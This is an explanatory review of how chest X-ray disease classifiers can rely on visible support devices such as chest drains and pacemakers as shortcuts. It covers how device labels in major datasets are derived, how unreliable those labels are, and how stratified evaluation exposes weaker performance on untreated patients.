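# Support devices and treatment markers as shortcuts in chest radiograph classifiers

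## What are support devices, and why would a classifier rely on them?

On a chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, bone and metal appear white, air appears nearly black, and fluid and soft tissue appear gray. Hospitals take chest radiographs to look for lung and heart disease and to check the position of equipment they have put into the patient. Radiologists call this equipment support devices, a term that covers any tube, line, drain or implant visible on the image, such as an endotracheal tube, a central venous catheter or a pacemaker.

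Researchers and companies now train neural networks to detect disease on chest radiographs. Sick patients have more support devices than healthy ones, so a network can score well by recognising the devices without learning what the disease looks like. Such a network would do worst on untreated patients, who have the disease but do not yet have the device that usually accompanies its treatment. How much real classifiers rely on devices depends on the disease and the device, and most of the direct tests concern chest drains and pacemakers.

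### The findings

A finding is an abnormality that a classifier has to detect. Five recur in this literature, and *TIM* (2026), a paper on generating radiology reports, collects short definitions of several from radiology references. Pleural effusion is fluid in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall. A small effusion blunts the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and a large one whitens the lower chest evenly. Pneumothorax is air in the same space, and its main sign is a thin curved line where the lung's edge has separated from the chest wall. Pneumonia is a lung infection that appears as an opacity, a whitened area, sometimes with air-filled bronchi visible inside it.

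Pulmonary edema is excess fluid in the lung tissue itself, typically seen as a diffuse haze on both sides. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, which radiologists usually judge from the width of the heart's shadow relative to the chest. The two often occur together because a failing heart tends to produce both. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why its image editor kept adding one with the other.

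### How a classifier learns from labelled images

The usual procedure is easiest to follow in CheXpert, a public dataset from Stanford Hospital. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, gathered 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients along with the radiologists' written reports. They wrote a rule-based program that searched each report for 14 observations (12 abnormalities, "support devices" and "no finding") and marked those it found as positive, negative or uncertain. They then trained a convolutional neural network on the images, at 320 by 320 pixels, to output a probability for each observation. Leaving the uncertain labels aside, training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

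$$L = -\sum_{o} \left[\, y_o \log p_o + (1-y_o)\log(1-p_o) \,\right]$$

Here $y_o$ is 1 if the label for observation $o$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, and $p_o$ is the network's probability. The loss does not depend on where in the image the evidence lies, so a network that gets the effusion probability right from a drain has the same loss as one that gets it right from the fluid.

Developers report the result using standard measures such as sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model classifies correctly at a chosen threshold, and specificity is the same share for negative cases. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images, Irvin and colleagues' models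 reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 for cardiomegaly and 0.93 to 0.94 for edema and effusion.

These numbers are averages over the patients in the test set, so a classifier can score well by using shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature other than the finding itself that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. If the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, the shortcut usually works on them too, and the score stays high.

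### The devices and the findings they accompany

Support devices are the most common observation in CheXpert's training set, appearing in 56.4% of studies according to the labels that Irvin and colleagues extracted. Effusion appears in 40.3%, edema in 26.1%, cardiomegaly in 12.3%, pneumothorax in 9.2% and pneumonia in 2.4%. Repeat imaging probably explains some of the high rate for devices. *PCXR-Copilot* (2026) describes routine, often daily radiographs of children in intensive care who have several devices at once, and adds that the devices make edema harder to assess.

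The chest drain, or chest tube, has the most direct link to a finding because it treats that finding. A doctor passes it through the chest wall into the pleural space to let out air (a pneumothorax) or fluid (an effusion). In *Chest X-ray Interpretation*, a review for radiologists, Gambato, Scotti and colleagues (2023) describe drains of many bores and shapes, all with a strip that blocks X-rays and has a small gap at the first side hole. The tip should lie towards the top and front of the chest to drain a pneumothorax and towards the bottom and back to drain an effusion. Drains are also placed after heart and chest surgery, so a drain alone does not establish either finding. After a drain is removed, a thickened line can remain along its track, and Gambato and colleagues warn radiologists against mistaking it for a pneumothorax.

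Pacemakers are linked to findings less directly, since they treat a cause or companion of the finding rather than the finding itself. The pacemaker's generator sits under the skin near the collarbone, and its leads run through the veins into the chambers of the heart. An implantable defibrillator looks similar except for its shock coils, which are thick metal segments near the ends of the leads. Both devices treat the heart's rhythm, and the disease that disturbs the rhythm can also enlarge the heart and back fluid up into the lungs. A pacemaker therefore tends to accompany cardiomegaly and edema, although many people with pacemakers have neither. Devices that take over part of the heart's work indicate more severe disease. Ventricular assist devices have a pump large enough to hide part of the lung behind it, whereas an intra-aortic balloon pump shows up only as two small radiopaque marks.

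Other devices say little about any particular finding and a good deal about how ill the patient is:

- An endotracheal tube is a wide plastic tube in the windpipe, visible through its radiopaque strip, with its tip about 5 cm above the point where the airway divides. It connects the patient to a ventilator. Patients who need one may have pneumonia, edema, effusion or several of these. A tracheostomy tube, which enters through the neck, replaces it when ventilation goes on for long.
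- A central venous catheter is a thin white line that usually enters at the neck or below the collarbone and ends near the right atrium. Critically ill patients get one, and so do patients on prolonged intravenous treatment. The variant that enters from an arm vein serves medium- and long-term treatment. A port, with its small round chamber under the skin, mostly marks patients with cancer or blood disease.
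- A Swan-Ganz catheter follows a similar route but continues through the heart into the pulmonary artery, where it measures pressure.
- A nasogastric tube runs down the midline and across the diaphragm into the stomach, for feeding or drainage.

Sometimes the device comes before the finding. Gambato and colleagues list pneumothorax among the most common complications of central venous catheters and ports, and hospitals take a radiograph after insertion partly to rule it out. A nasogastric tube that enters the airway can lead to aspiration pneumonia. Training on labels does not distinguish these cases from those in which the device treats the finding, because the loss reflects only that the two occur together.

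"Treatment marker" is the broader term for any visible sign that a patient has been treated or monitored. It includes the steel wires that close the breastbone after open-heart surgery and the electrocardiogram (ECG) leads on the skin, which the same review lists as a potential source of confusion for human readers. These markers can affect models too. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a supplementary experiment in which a multimodal model had to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert images. "Wiring" was one of the concepts that most influenced its answers, and the images that activated this concept most strongly showed pacemaker wires and ECG leads. The experiment did not test edema or effusion separately.

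The way staff take the X-ray carries similar information. Patients too ill to stand or travel get a portable film at the bedside, often lying down, with the beam passing from front to back. This magnifies the heart's shadow, which makes cardiomegaly harder to judge. Cooke and colleagues give the supine view as an example of a feature that a network can associate with several findings at once, because it is more common in sicker patients. Portable films and devices tend to occur in the same patients, so when an experiment varies only one of them, some of the measured effect can come from the other.

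### Why a device is easier to learn than a faint opacity

Manufacturers put radiopaque strips in tubes to make the tubes visible on radiographs. The strips appear as sharp, high-contrast edges with much the same shape in every patient. Edema, by contrast, has no edge, and a small effusion changes one corner of the image by a few shades of grey.

Detection scores fit this description, with exceptions. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) reports AUROCs for two models, DiffChest and CheXzero. DiffChest scored 0.978 for endotracheal tubes, 0.978 for pacemakers and 0.988 for signs of breastbone surgery, compared with 0.943 for effusion, 0.899 for cardiomegaly and 0.894 for alveolar pattern, the kind of opacity that pneumonia and edema can cause. CheXzero scored 0.992 for pacemakers and 0.903 for cardiomegaly,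 but 0.971 for effusion and only 0.810 for breastbone surgery. In both models, the score for pacemakers was well above the score for cardiomegaly but only slightly above the score for effusion. These scores also depend on label accuracy, so they are an imperfect guide to how quickly a network learns to detect something.

A similar pattern appears in limb radiographs. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify limb images as normal or abnormal. Its AUROC was 0.98 on abnormal images with metal hardware and 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease, even though hardware appeared in only 11% of the images and degenerative disease in 43%. Part of the difference is due to the labels for degenerative disease, which were much less reliable.

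Whether a network uses a feature that correlates with the label also depends on how easy the feature is to learn. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* by training networks to tell coats from dresses in composite images. The clothing was in the bottom half, and the top half held a second picture that matched the label perfectly during training. When the second picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to classify than the clothing, the network scored 99.95% on held-out images of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to 50.75% when the researchers blanked out the top half, so it had learned nothing useful about clothing. When the second picture was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than the clothing, accuracy was still 98.95% with the top half blanked out, so the network had relied on the clothing instead.

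Real devices never match a label perfectly, so the strength of the correlation also matters. *Complexity Matters* (2024) used controlled data to vary the strength of the correlation and the simplicity of the spurious feature separately. The network learned the real feature more slowly when the correlation was stronger or the spurious feature was simpler, and it retained the spurious feature even after it had fully learned the real one. If the same holds for radiographs, a classifier could learn to recognize an effusion and still raise its effusion score when a drain is present. This is an inference, because neither the composite pictures nor the controlled data included devices.

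### A worked example with effusion

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give counts that show how well a classifier can do by relying on a device. They tested a training method meant to reduce this reliance on a subset of CheXpert, which they divided into four groups.

| | Device visible | No device visible |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 2,600 | 260 |
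| Healthy | 350 | 3,456 |

A classifier that predicts effusion whenever a device is present would be right for 2,600 + 3,456 of the 6,666 images, or about 91%. Its sensitivity and specificity would also be about 91%, and its AUROC would be 0.91. It would miss all 260 effusions without a device and raise a false alarm on all 350 healthy patients with one, but a developer who saw only the overall figures might think it performs well. In a clinic where nobody had a device, its sensitivity would be zero.

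The cause is skew, the difference in how common a finding is between patients with and without a device. Here 88% of the images with a device show an effusion, against 7% of those without. A network can lower its cross-entropy loss by using this difference. If it output 43% for every image, the overall share of effusions, its average loss would be 0.68. If it recognised devices perfectly and nothing else, it could output 88% for images with a device and 7% for the rest, which would reduce the loss to 0.30 with no information from the lungs. About 70% of the remaining loss would come from the 610 images that show a device without an effusion or an effusion without a device, and these images provide most of the training signal for learning what fluid looks like.

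The device proportions are almost certainly curated. Kumar and colleagues call the dataset "contrived" and say they removed patients with other diseases, but they do not explain how the proportions arose. The ratio of effusions with devices to effusions without is exactly ten to one, which is unlikely to be chance. *DeCoDEx* (Fathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, describes creating a similar CheXpert set with a majority-to-minority ratio of 90 to 10, and its training counts are 6,653 and 665 in both classes. Even without deliberate selection, excluding other diseases would have strengthened the link between devices and effusion, because it removes many patients who have a device for some other reason.

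The full dataset cannot support such a strong rule. Irvin and colleagues count 105,831 studies with a positive device label and 75,696 with a positive effusion label among the 187,641 training studies. Even if all those effusions came with a device, more than 30,000 studies would have a device and no positive effusion label, so the rule would be right at most 84% of the time. The real figure must be lower because some effusions have no device.

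Trained networks do not follow the rule completely either. Fathi and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on their 90-to-10 device set. It correctly classified 92.7% of effusions with a device and 75.2% of those without, a gap of 17.5 points, whereas following the rule exactly would give a gap of 100. The gap was small among healthy patients, with 84.9% correct with a device and 87.0% without. For comparison, they built a set in which the "device" was a black dot of fixed size at the centre of the image. There the classifier found 97% of effusions with the dot and 2.2% of those without, and it correctly classified only 8% of healthy patients who had the dot. The dot set was much smaller, which may have increased the classifier's reliance on the dot, but the dot was also clearly easier to learn. A separate detector identified it almost perfectly, while the detector for real devices scored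 between 79% and 92% depending on the group. A pacemaker on its own may be easy to recognise, but "any support device" includes many kinds of object, which a network has to learn separately.

This is direct evidence on effusion, but it comes from a dataset that exaggerates the problem. Another possible explanation is that effusions without a device may be smaller and harder for radiologists to see too. The healthy patients help separate the two explanations, because a network that uses the device should score them higher when they have one. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that pattern with drains. The model's confidence in pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The 2-point gap among healthy patients in the effusion experiment is only weak evidence of the same pattern, because the test set had just 138 healthy images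 with a device.

### The chest drain result of 2020

The concern took its present form with an audit of a pneumothorax classifier, released as a preprint in 2019 and in a longer conference version by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020). A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found them in 80%. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure therefore mostly reflected patients who had already been treated, while the untreated cases are the life-threatening ones. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found a similar pattern with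 new models trained on CheXpert. They tested each model on 300 pneumothoraces, all with drains or all without, against 300 images that had neither pneumothorax nor drain. The AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without on CheXpert, and 0.81 and 0.66 on the NIH images. A network that recognised only drains would have scored 1.0 with drains and 0.5 without, so these models were also using substantial information other than the drain.

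*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap on the NIH data, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, for a classifier built on a frozen image encoder. This does not contradict the earlier finding. The study also divided the images without pneumothorax by drain status, so a drain could no longer separate positive from negative cases within either group. Another network had generated some of the drain labels used for this grouping, and some of those labels were wrong.

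## How do large radiograph datasets record devices, and how reliable are the labels?

To compare a classifier's performance on patients with and without a device, researchers need a device label for every image. The label can come from the radiologist's report, a person who looks at the image, or a detection model. These sources often disagree, and some of the public datasets used in most of the research don't record devices.

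### What each dataset records

| Dataset | Size | Device information | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | One combined label, "support devices" | Rule-based program applied to reports |
| MIMIC-CXR | About 377,000 images, 228,000 reports | The same combined label | Automatic extraction from reports |
| PadChest | 160,868 images, 67,000 patients | Separate labels for types of tube | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest |
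| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | None | Text mining for 14 diseases |

MIMIC-CXR comes from a hospital in Boston and PadChest from one in Spain. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) describe the 14-category scheme that CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR share in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*. The details for PadChest and the NIH images come from Damgaard, Eriksen and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*. In the PadChest tube images they studied, a neural network supplied 90.4% of the labels and physicians supplied the rest. Both worked from the radiology reports, so even the physicians' labels record what a radiologist wrote about the image.

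CheXpert's 56.4% device prevalence is little help in judging whether devices are more common in images with particular findings. Irvin and colleagues published a total for each label but did not cross-tabulate them, so the totals are consistent with anywhere from none to all of the effusions appearing with a device. The same is true of edema and cardiomegaly, which are rarer. The counts in Kumar and colleagues' effusion subset are broken down by both effusion and device, but that subset exaggerates the link between them. Anyone with the label files can count the overlap directly, though any errors in the labels will carry over into the count.

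### How a report becomes a label

A rule-based labeller like CheXpert's recognises a device by phrases such as "pacemaker" or "endotracheal tube". It checks the surrounding words for negation or doubt, then combines all mentions of an observation into one label for the study. If it finds no mention, it leaves the label blank.

Cross-entropy training needs a 0 or a 1, so developers commonly turn a blank label, where the report doesn't mention the finding, into a 0. This does limited harm for a disease like pneumothorax, because radiologists often report its absence. They almost never report the absence of devices. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists code 735 MIMIC-CXR reports, with "not mentioned" as a separate option. In the findings section, where the reporting radiologist describes the image, 335 reports explicitly ruled out pneumothorax and 243 ruled out effusion, but only 10 ruled out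 support devices. Another 235 mentioned a device, which leaves 490 with no device code. Nearly every 0 in a device label derived from report text therefore means only that the report didn't mention a device.

A report that doesn't mention a device is only weak evidence that the radiograph shows none, because many reports describe only what has changed since the previous radiograph. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) includes examples from a report-generation project at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Some contain the phrase "Remainder unchanged", which can cover a line or tube already in place without naming it.

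A labeller can also make the opposite error and record a device that is absent from the radiograph. One of the radiologist-written reports describes a pneumothorax that "decreased in size on a subsequent radiograph after a thoracostomy tube was placed". The tube, a chest drain, was apparently inserted after the radiograph that the report describes, so a labeller that only matched the phrase would put an untreated patient in the device group. Another report mentions a central line only to note its removal.

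### How far the sources disagree

Fytas and colleagues also had two radiologists label the 735 MIMIC-CXR images without seeing the reports. They coded the reports' findings and impression sections separately. (The impression is the short interpretation at the end.) The counts for support devices were:

| Source | Positive | Uncertain | Negative | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist, image only | 176 (23.9%) | 19 | 540 | – |
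| Second radiologist, image only | 361 (49.1%) | 14 | 360 | – |
| Findings text | 235 (32.0%) | 0 | 10 | 490 |
| Impression text | 132 (18.0%) | 0 | 5 | 598 |

The "not mentioned" figures are the 735 minus the published codes. The images came from MIMIC-CXR's expert-annotated test set, with others added to match the database's demographics, so these percentages don't measure device prevalence in the whole database.

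The second radiologist marked a device on at least 185 images where the first did not, a quarter of the sample. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for "positive or not" is at most 0.49 here, the value if the second radiologist marked every image that the first did. Fytas and colleagues left support devices out of their agreement analysis because they were interested in diseases, so they neither report kappa nor explain why the radiologists disagreed.

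The most likely reason is that the two radiologists counted different things, because "support devices" has no agreed definition. The annotators for *PCXR-Copilot* labelled sternal wires, vascular clips and ECG stickers as devices, whereas Sharma and colleagues' scheme covers nine types of line and tube but not pacemakers. A radiologist who ignored external leads and old surgical hardware would mark far fewer images than one who counted them. The first radiologist may also have overlooked some devices, but the published totals don't show how much each cause contributed to the gap.

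Device rates varied much less between annotators in 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals than in MIMIC-CXR. The two image annotators marked devices in 47.5% and 42.2% of the Cambridge studies, and the two people who coded the reports found them in 43.7% and 42.9%. Similar totals do not prove agreement on the same images. A senior radiologist resolved the disagreements, but the resolved device counts match the second annotator's exactly, so they add little as an independent check.

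Reports mention devices less often in the impression than in the findings because radiologists describe what they see in the findings and answer the clinical question in the impression, and a correctly placed tube is seldom part of that answer. At least 103 of the 235 reports with a device in the findings had none in the impression. Irvin and colleagues ran their labeller on the impression, so CheXpert's labels can miss devices mentioned only in the findings. The 18% figure does not apply to CheXpert, however, since their labeller found devices in more than half of the Stanford studies. Stanford's patients may have had more devices, or its radiologists may have mentioned them in the impression more often.

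Labels for the findings also vary by source, some much more than others. In the MIMIC-CXR sample, the totals for effusion were fairly similar, at 176 and 209 from the images and 182 and 161 from the two report sections. The totals for edema were 7 and 3 from the images but 106 and 102 from the reports, and those for cardiomegaly were 27 and 9 from the images but 188 and 101 from the reports. A cross-tabulation of devices with edema would therefore depend heavily on the source of the edema labels. Damgaard and colleagues likewise found little or no agreement on edema between the NIH dataset's text-mined labels and later expert reviews of the images.

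Fytas and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to clinical history, which the reporting radiologist has and the image annotator does not. A radiologist who knows that a patient is being treated for heart failure is more likely to report a hazy lung as edema. Some of the association between devices and edema could therefore come from the reporting itself, although the study did not test this.

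### Labels that researchers added later

The NIH dataset has no device labels, so Damgaard and colleagues created some. Two of them, neither with a medical background, studied annotation guidelines and then looked for chest drains in 3,709 images with a pneumothorax label. Each scored every image from 0 (certainly no drain) to 1 (certainly a drain) in steps of 0.25. They combined the scores where both were certain, which produced labels for 3,543 images. They also labelled chest drains, tracheostomy tubes, nasogastric tubes and endotracheal tubes in 1,011 PadChest images. The collection is now called NEATX.

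On PadChest, agreement between the non-experts and the existing labels (kappa) was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, 0.72 for drains, and moderate for the other two types. Some of the disagreement may be due to the reports, since PadChest's labels come from their text and the non-experts looked at the images.

Damgaard and colleagues labelled drains in the NIH dataset but excluded every patient whose images a radiologist had already labelled, so the two sets of labels cannot be compared directly. Instead, they trained a drain detector on their own non-expert labels and tested it on the radiologist's. It reached AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.90 on two batches of the radiologist's labels, and 0.92 on held-out non-expert labels. Non-expert labels therefore seem good enough to train a drain detector.

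Every image in the NIH part of NEATX has a pneumothorax label, so it cannot show how common drains are in patients without pneumothorax, which is needed to measure skew. Pedersen and colleagues therefore needed drain labels for the other images too, and some of these came from a network. CheXpert's combined label does not identify pacemakers, so researchers studying pacemakers in that dataset must first add their own labels.

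Other collections were made to help doctors check where a tube ends. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) ran a competition in 2021 with a dataset called CLiP. *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness* (Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn, 2024) describes its 30,083 radiographs, which are labelled with the position of endotracheal tubes, nasogastric tubes and central venous catheters as normal, borderline or abnormal. About 9,000 also have traced outlines. A position label implies that the device is present, so CLiP can also provide device labels for these tubes. It has no labels for drains or pacemakers.

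*PCXR-Copilot* introduced the most detailed dataset, a small, recent collection of 1,000 radiographs of children in cardiac intensive care, with a mask for each device. Chest tubes appear in 354 images, endotracheal tubes in 423 and nasogastric tubes in 578. Permanent pacemaker wires appear in 173 but pacemaker generators in 136, so the number of "pacemaker" images depends on which part the annotator requires for that label. The typical image has 19 device instances from six categories. Reviewers chose only images with at least one device, so the dataset has no device-free comparison group.

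Language models can now separate device types without new annotation of images. *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight model to sort 203,602 chest radiograph examinations from a Munich hospital into 19 concepts, with separate ones for pacemakers, central venous access, chest drains and airway devices. Three radiology residents corrected the model's output on 200 reports. The F1 score, which combines the share of extracted labels that are right with the share of true labels found, ranged from 0.71 to 0.99, with a median of 0.89 across all fields, including diseases as well as devices. The residents started from the model's answers, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

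Sharma and colleagues used a language model to compare reports by the type, tip position, placement, number and change over time of the lines and tubes they describe. But better extraction cannot recover a device that the radiologist left out of the report, and radiologists disagree about what a correct report contains. When three radiologists reviewed each of 600 studies, 82% of the sentences flagged for errors or omissions were flagged by only one of them. In the radiologist-written reports, 38% of the flagged errors concerned lines and tubes.

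### How well detectors find devices

A detector that reads the image doesn't depend on the report mentioning a device, and the best detectors make few mistakes on familiar data. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial system on 2,557 studies from Australia and MIMIC-CXR. Its AUROC for presence was 0.9999 for endotracheal tubes, 0.9994 for nasogastric and other enteric tubes, and 0.9983 for central venous catheters. Several of the researchers worked for the vendor, and the test patients, although new to the system, came from some of the same sources as its training data. Three radiologists first looked for devices to create the reference labels, so a device that all three missed would count as absent.

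When a catheter was present, Tang and colleagues' system judged whether its position was unsatisfactory with an AUROC of 0.87 for jugular lines and 0.79 for the thinner catheters inserted through an arm vein. They did not publish scores by subtype for detecting whether a catheter was present, so it is unclear whether the system also misses the thinner ones more often.

Detectors with less training data do worse. Damgaard and colleagues' classifier for PadChest tubes scored 0.88 for tracheostomy tubes, 0.84 for drains, 0.75 for endotracheal tubes and 0.68 for nasogastric tubes on the non-expert labels. Drexel and colleagues used a far larger archive and reached 0.992 for pacemakers, 0.967 for central venous access, 0.955 for drains and 0.953 for airway devices. In the children's images, the best segmentation model in *PCXR-Copilot* had a Dice score of 78% for all devices together and 68% when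 it had to identify the common types. Dice measures the overlap between a predicted mask and the annotator's, so a detector can score poorly and still detect that a device is present.

Models that classify device position can perform much worse at a new hospital. Wongveerasin and colleagues trained a version of the model that won the CLiP competition and tested it on 303 intensive care patients in Bangkok. Its average AUROC for position fell from 0.967 on CLiP images to 0.70. It did worst on nasogastric tubes, at 0.54. Radiology residents scored only about 0.6 on these tubes, because the hospital used transparent ones. A modified version of the model had an AUROC for endotracheal tubes of 0.90 in patients without ECG leads and 0.78 in patients with them. The model also outlined some pacemakers as central venous catheters. These figures are for position, and performance would probably decline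 less for a detector of presence alone. Still, they suggest that automatic device labels are least reliable in patients with the most equipment.

### What label errors do to a measured gap

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 patients who all have an effusion, 600 with a device and 400 without. It detects 90% of the effusions in the first group and 70% in the second, so the true gap in sensitivity is 20 percentage points. Now suppose the device labels are wrong at random for 30% of the patients with a device and 5% of those without.

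The group labelled "device" then contains 420 patients with a device and 20 without. The group labelled "no device" contains 380 patients without a device and 180 with one. The classifier does well on those 180, which raises the second group's score.

| Device labels | Sensitivity, labelled "device" | Sensitivity, labelled "no device" | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 540/600 = 90.0% | 280/400 = 70.0% | 20.0 points |
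| Miss 30%, 5% false alarms | 392/440 = 89.1% | 428/560 = 76.4% | 12.7 points |
| Miss 63%, no false alarms | 200/222 = 90.0% | 620/778 = 79.7% | 10.3 points |

The last row uses the miss rate that the MIMIC-CXR impressions would have if the second radiologist's total were correct and every device mentioned in an impression were real. Half the gap disappears. In general,

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (p + n - 1)$$

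where $p$ is the share of "device" labels that are right and $n$ is the share of "no device" labels that are right, both among the patients in the comparison. Most of the distortion here falls on the patients without devices, whose sensitivity appears to be 76% or 80% when it is really 70%. A developer using these labels would overestimate how well the classifier works on untreated patients.

The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to how well the classifier performs, which may not be true. If a drain is too faint for the annotator to notice, the classifier may miss it too, and the mislabelled patients then raise the "no device" score less than the formula predicts. Errors can even widen the gap if radiologists write shorter reports for mild disease and leave out the devices, because the "no device" group would then include more small effusions that are hard to detect for reasons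 unrelated to devices. A gap measured with text-derived labels is therefore a safe lower bound only if the errors are close to random.

### What a combined label hides

Even a perfectly accurate "support devices" label would put a patient with a pacemaker and a patient on a ventilator in the same group. The two devices accompany different findings, and a classifier may rely on one but not the other. The classifier's average result over the group mostly reflects whichever device is more common.

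A combined device label can hide the effect of a rare device. Of Wongveerasin and colleagues' 303 intensive care patients, 178 had an endotracheal or similar airway tube and 7 had a pacemaker or implantable defibrillator. Suppose a pacemaker raised a classifier's sensitivity for cardiomegaly by 20 points and a breathing tube had no effect. If these were the only devices, no patient had both, and cardiomegaly was equally common in the two device groups, sensitivity would differ between patients with and without a device by 20 × 7/185, or less than one point. Pacemakers make up a larger share of devices outside intensive care, but a combined label would still dilute their effect. Effects in opposite directions could also cancel out.

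The combined label also makes it hard to identify untreated patients. A patient with an old pacemaker and a new effusion has had no treatment for the effusion, but the label groups that patient with those who have a drain. Separate labels for drains and pacemakers would let researchers test classifiers on only the patients whose finding is untreated. Of the four large datasets, only PadChest has such labels.

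## Do classifiers perform worse on patients without visible devices?

Most research models tested so far are worse at detecting pneumothorax in patients without a chest drain. Published comparisons for other findings are few and small, and there are almost none for edema and pneumonia. A performance gap can also have causes other than the device, since patients without devices tend to have milder disease.

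### How stratified evaluation works

Stratified evaluation measures performance separately for images with and without a device. The tester runs the model on images it did not see in training, each labeled for the finding and for a device. These labels divide the scores into four groups, according to whether the finding is present and whether a device is present. The result depends on which groups the tester compares.

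AUROC within a device group compares pairs of sick and healthy patients who either both have a device or both lack one, so the device cannot help the model tell them apart. AUROC over all patients also includes pairs in which only one patient has a device. If sick patients usually have devices and healthy ones usually don't, a model that recognises devices will rank most of those pairs correctly. Sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold best reflect clinical use, because a hospital normally applies the same threshold to everyone.

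These measures can disagree badly, as a hypothetical model shows. Suppose its score rises by 1 if the patient has the disease and by 1.5 if a device is visible, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1:

$$S = D + 1.5\,V + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1)$$

Here $D$ is 1 for sick patients and $V$ is 1 for patients with a device. Suppose also that 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy patients have a device. Within either device group, the scores of a sick and a healthy patient differ by 1 on average, with a variance of 2, so the AUROC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.76$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over all patients, 81% of sick–healthy pairs have a device on the sick patient only, 18% have the same device status, and 1% have a device on the healthy patient only. The overall AUROC is the weighted average:

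$$0.81\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2.5}{\sqrt2}\right)+0.18\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)+0.01\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-0.5}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx 0.92$$

At a threshold of 1.5, the four categories look like this:

| Patients | Average score | Classified as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, device | 2.5 | 84% |
| Sick, no device | 1.0 | 31% |
| Healthy, device | 1.5 | 50% |
| Healthy, no device | 0.0 | 7% |

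Overall sensitivity is 79% and specificity is 89%, yet the model misses more than two-thirds of the sick patients who have no device.

Equal AUROC within the two groups therefore does not rule out reliance on devices, because the device adds the same amount to every score in its group and leaves the ranking there unchanged. Testers can detect the reliance by applying the same threshold to both groups or by comparing patients across groups. The AUROC is 0.96 for sick patients with a device against healthy patients without one, but 0.36, which is worse than chance, for sick patients without a device against healthy patients with one.

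### Pneumothorax with and without a drain

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compared patients across groups because none of their images without pneumothorax showed a drain. With this design, the hypothetical model would score 0.96 with devices and 0.76 without.

They trained models on 4,000 to 24,000 CheXpert images, three times at each size. The AUROC was higher for pneumothoraces with drains than for those without, by 0.08 to 0.11 on CheXpert and by 0.12 to 0.17 on the NIH images. Performance on undrained pneumothoraces improved with more training data, from 0.70 to 0.77 on CheXpert, but the gap on the NIH images was still 0.16 with 24,000 training images.

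*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on six newer models. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a radiograph and its report get similar representations. The resulting model can classify an image without further training. Sourget and colleagues measured each image's similarity to the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings" and converted the two similarities into a probability.

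They tested the models on NIH images, from a test set of 25,596, and reported an adjusted area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of positive classifications that are right, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The adjustment accounts for how common the finding is:

$$\text{adjusted AUPRC} = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{AUPRC})}{\log(\text{prevalence})}$$

Guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. Five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on images with drains than on images without them. CXR-CLIP did not, although the paper's abstract says all six models performed worse without drains. CXR-CLIP had little room to do worse, since its pneumothorax AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.48), where 0.5 is chance. The text gives no intervals for the differences between images with and without drains.

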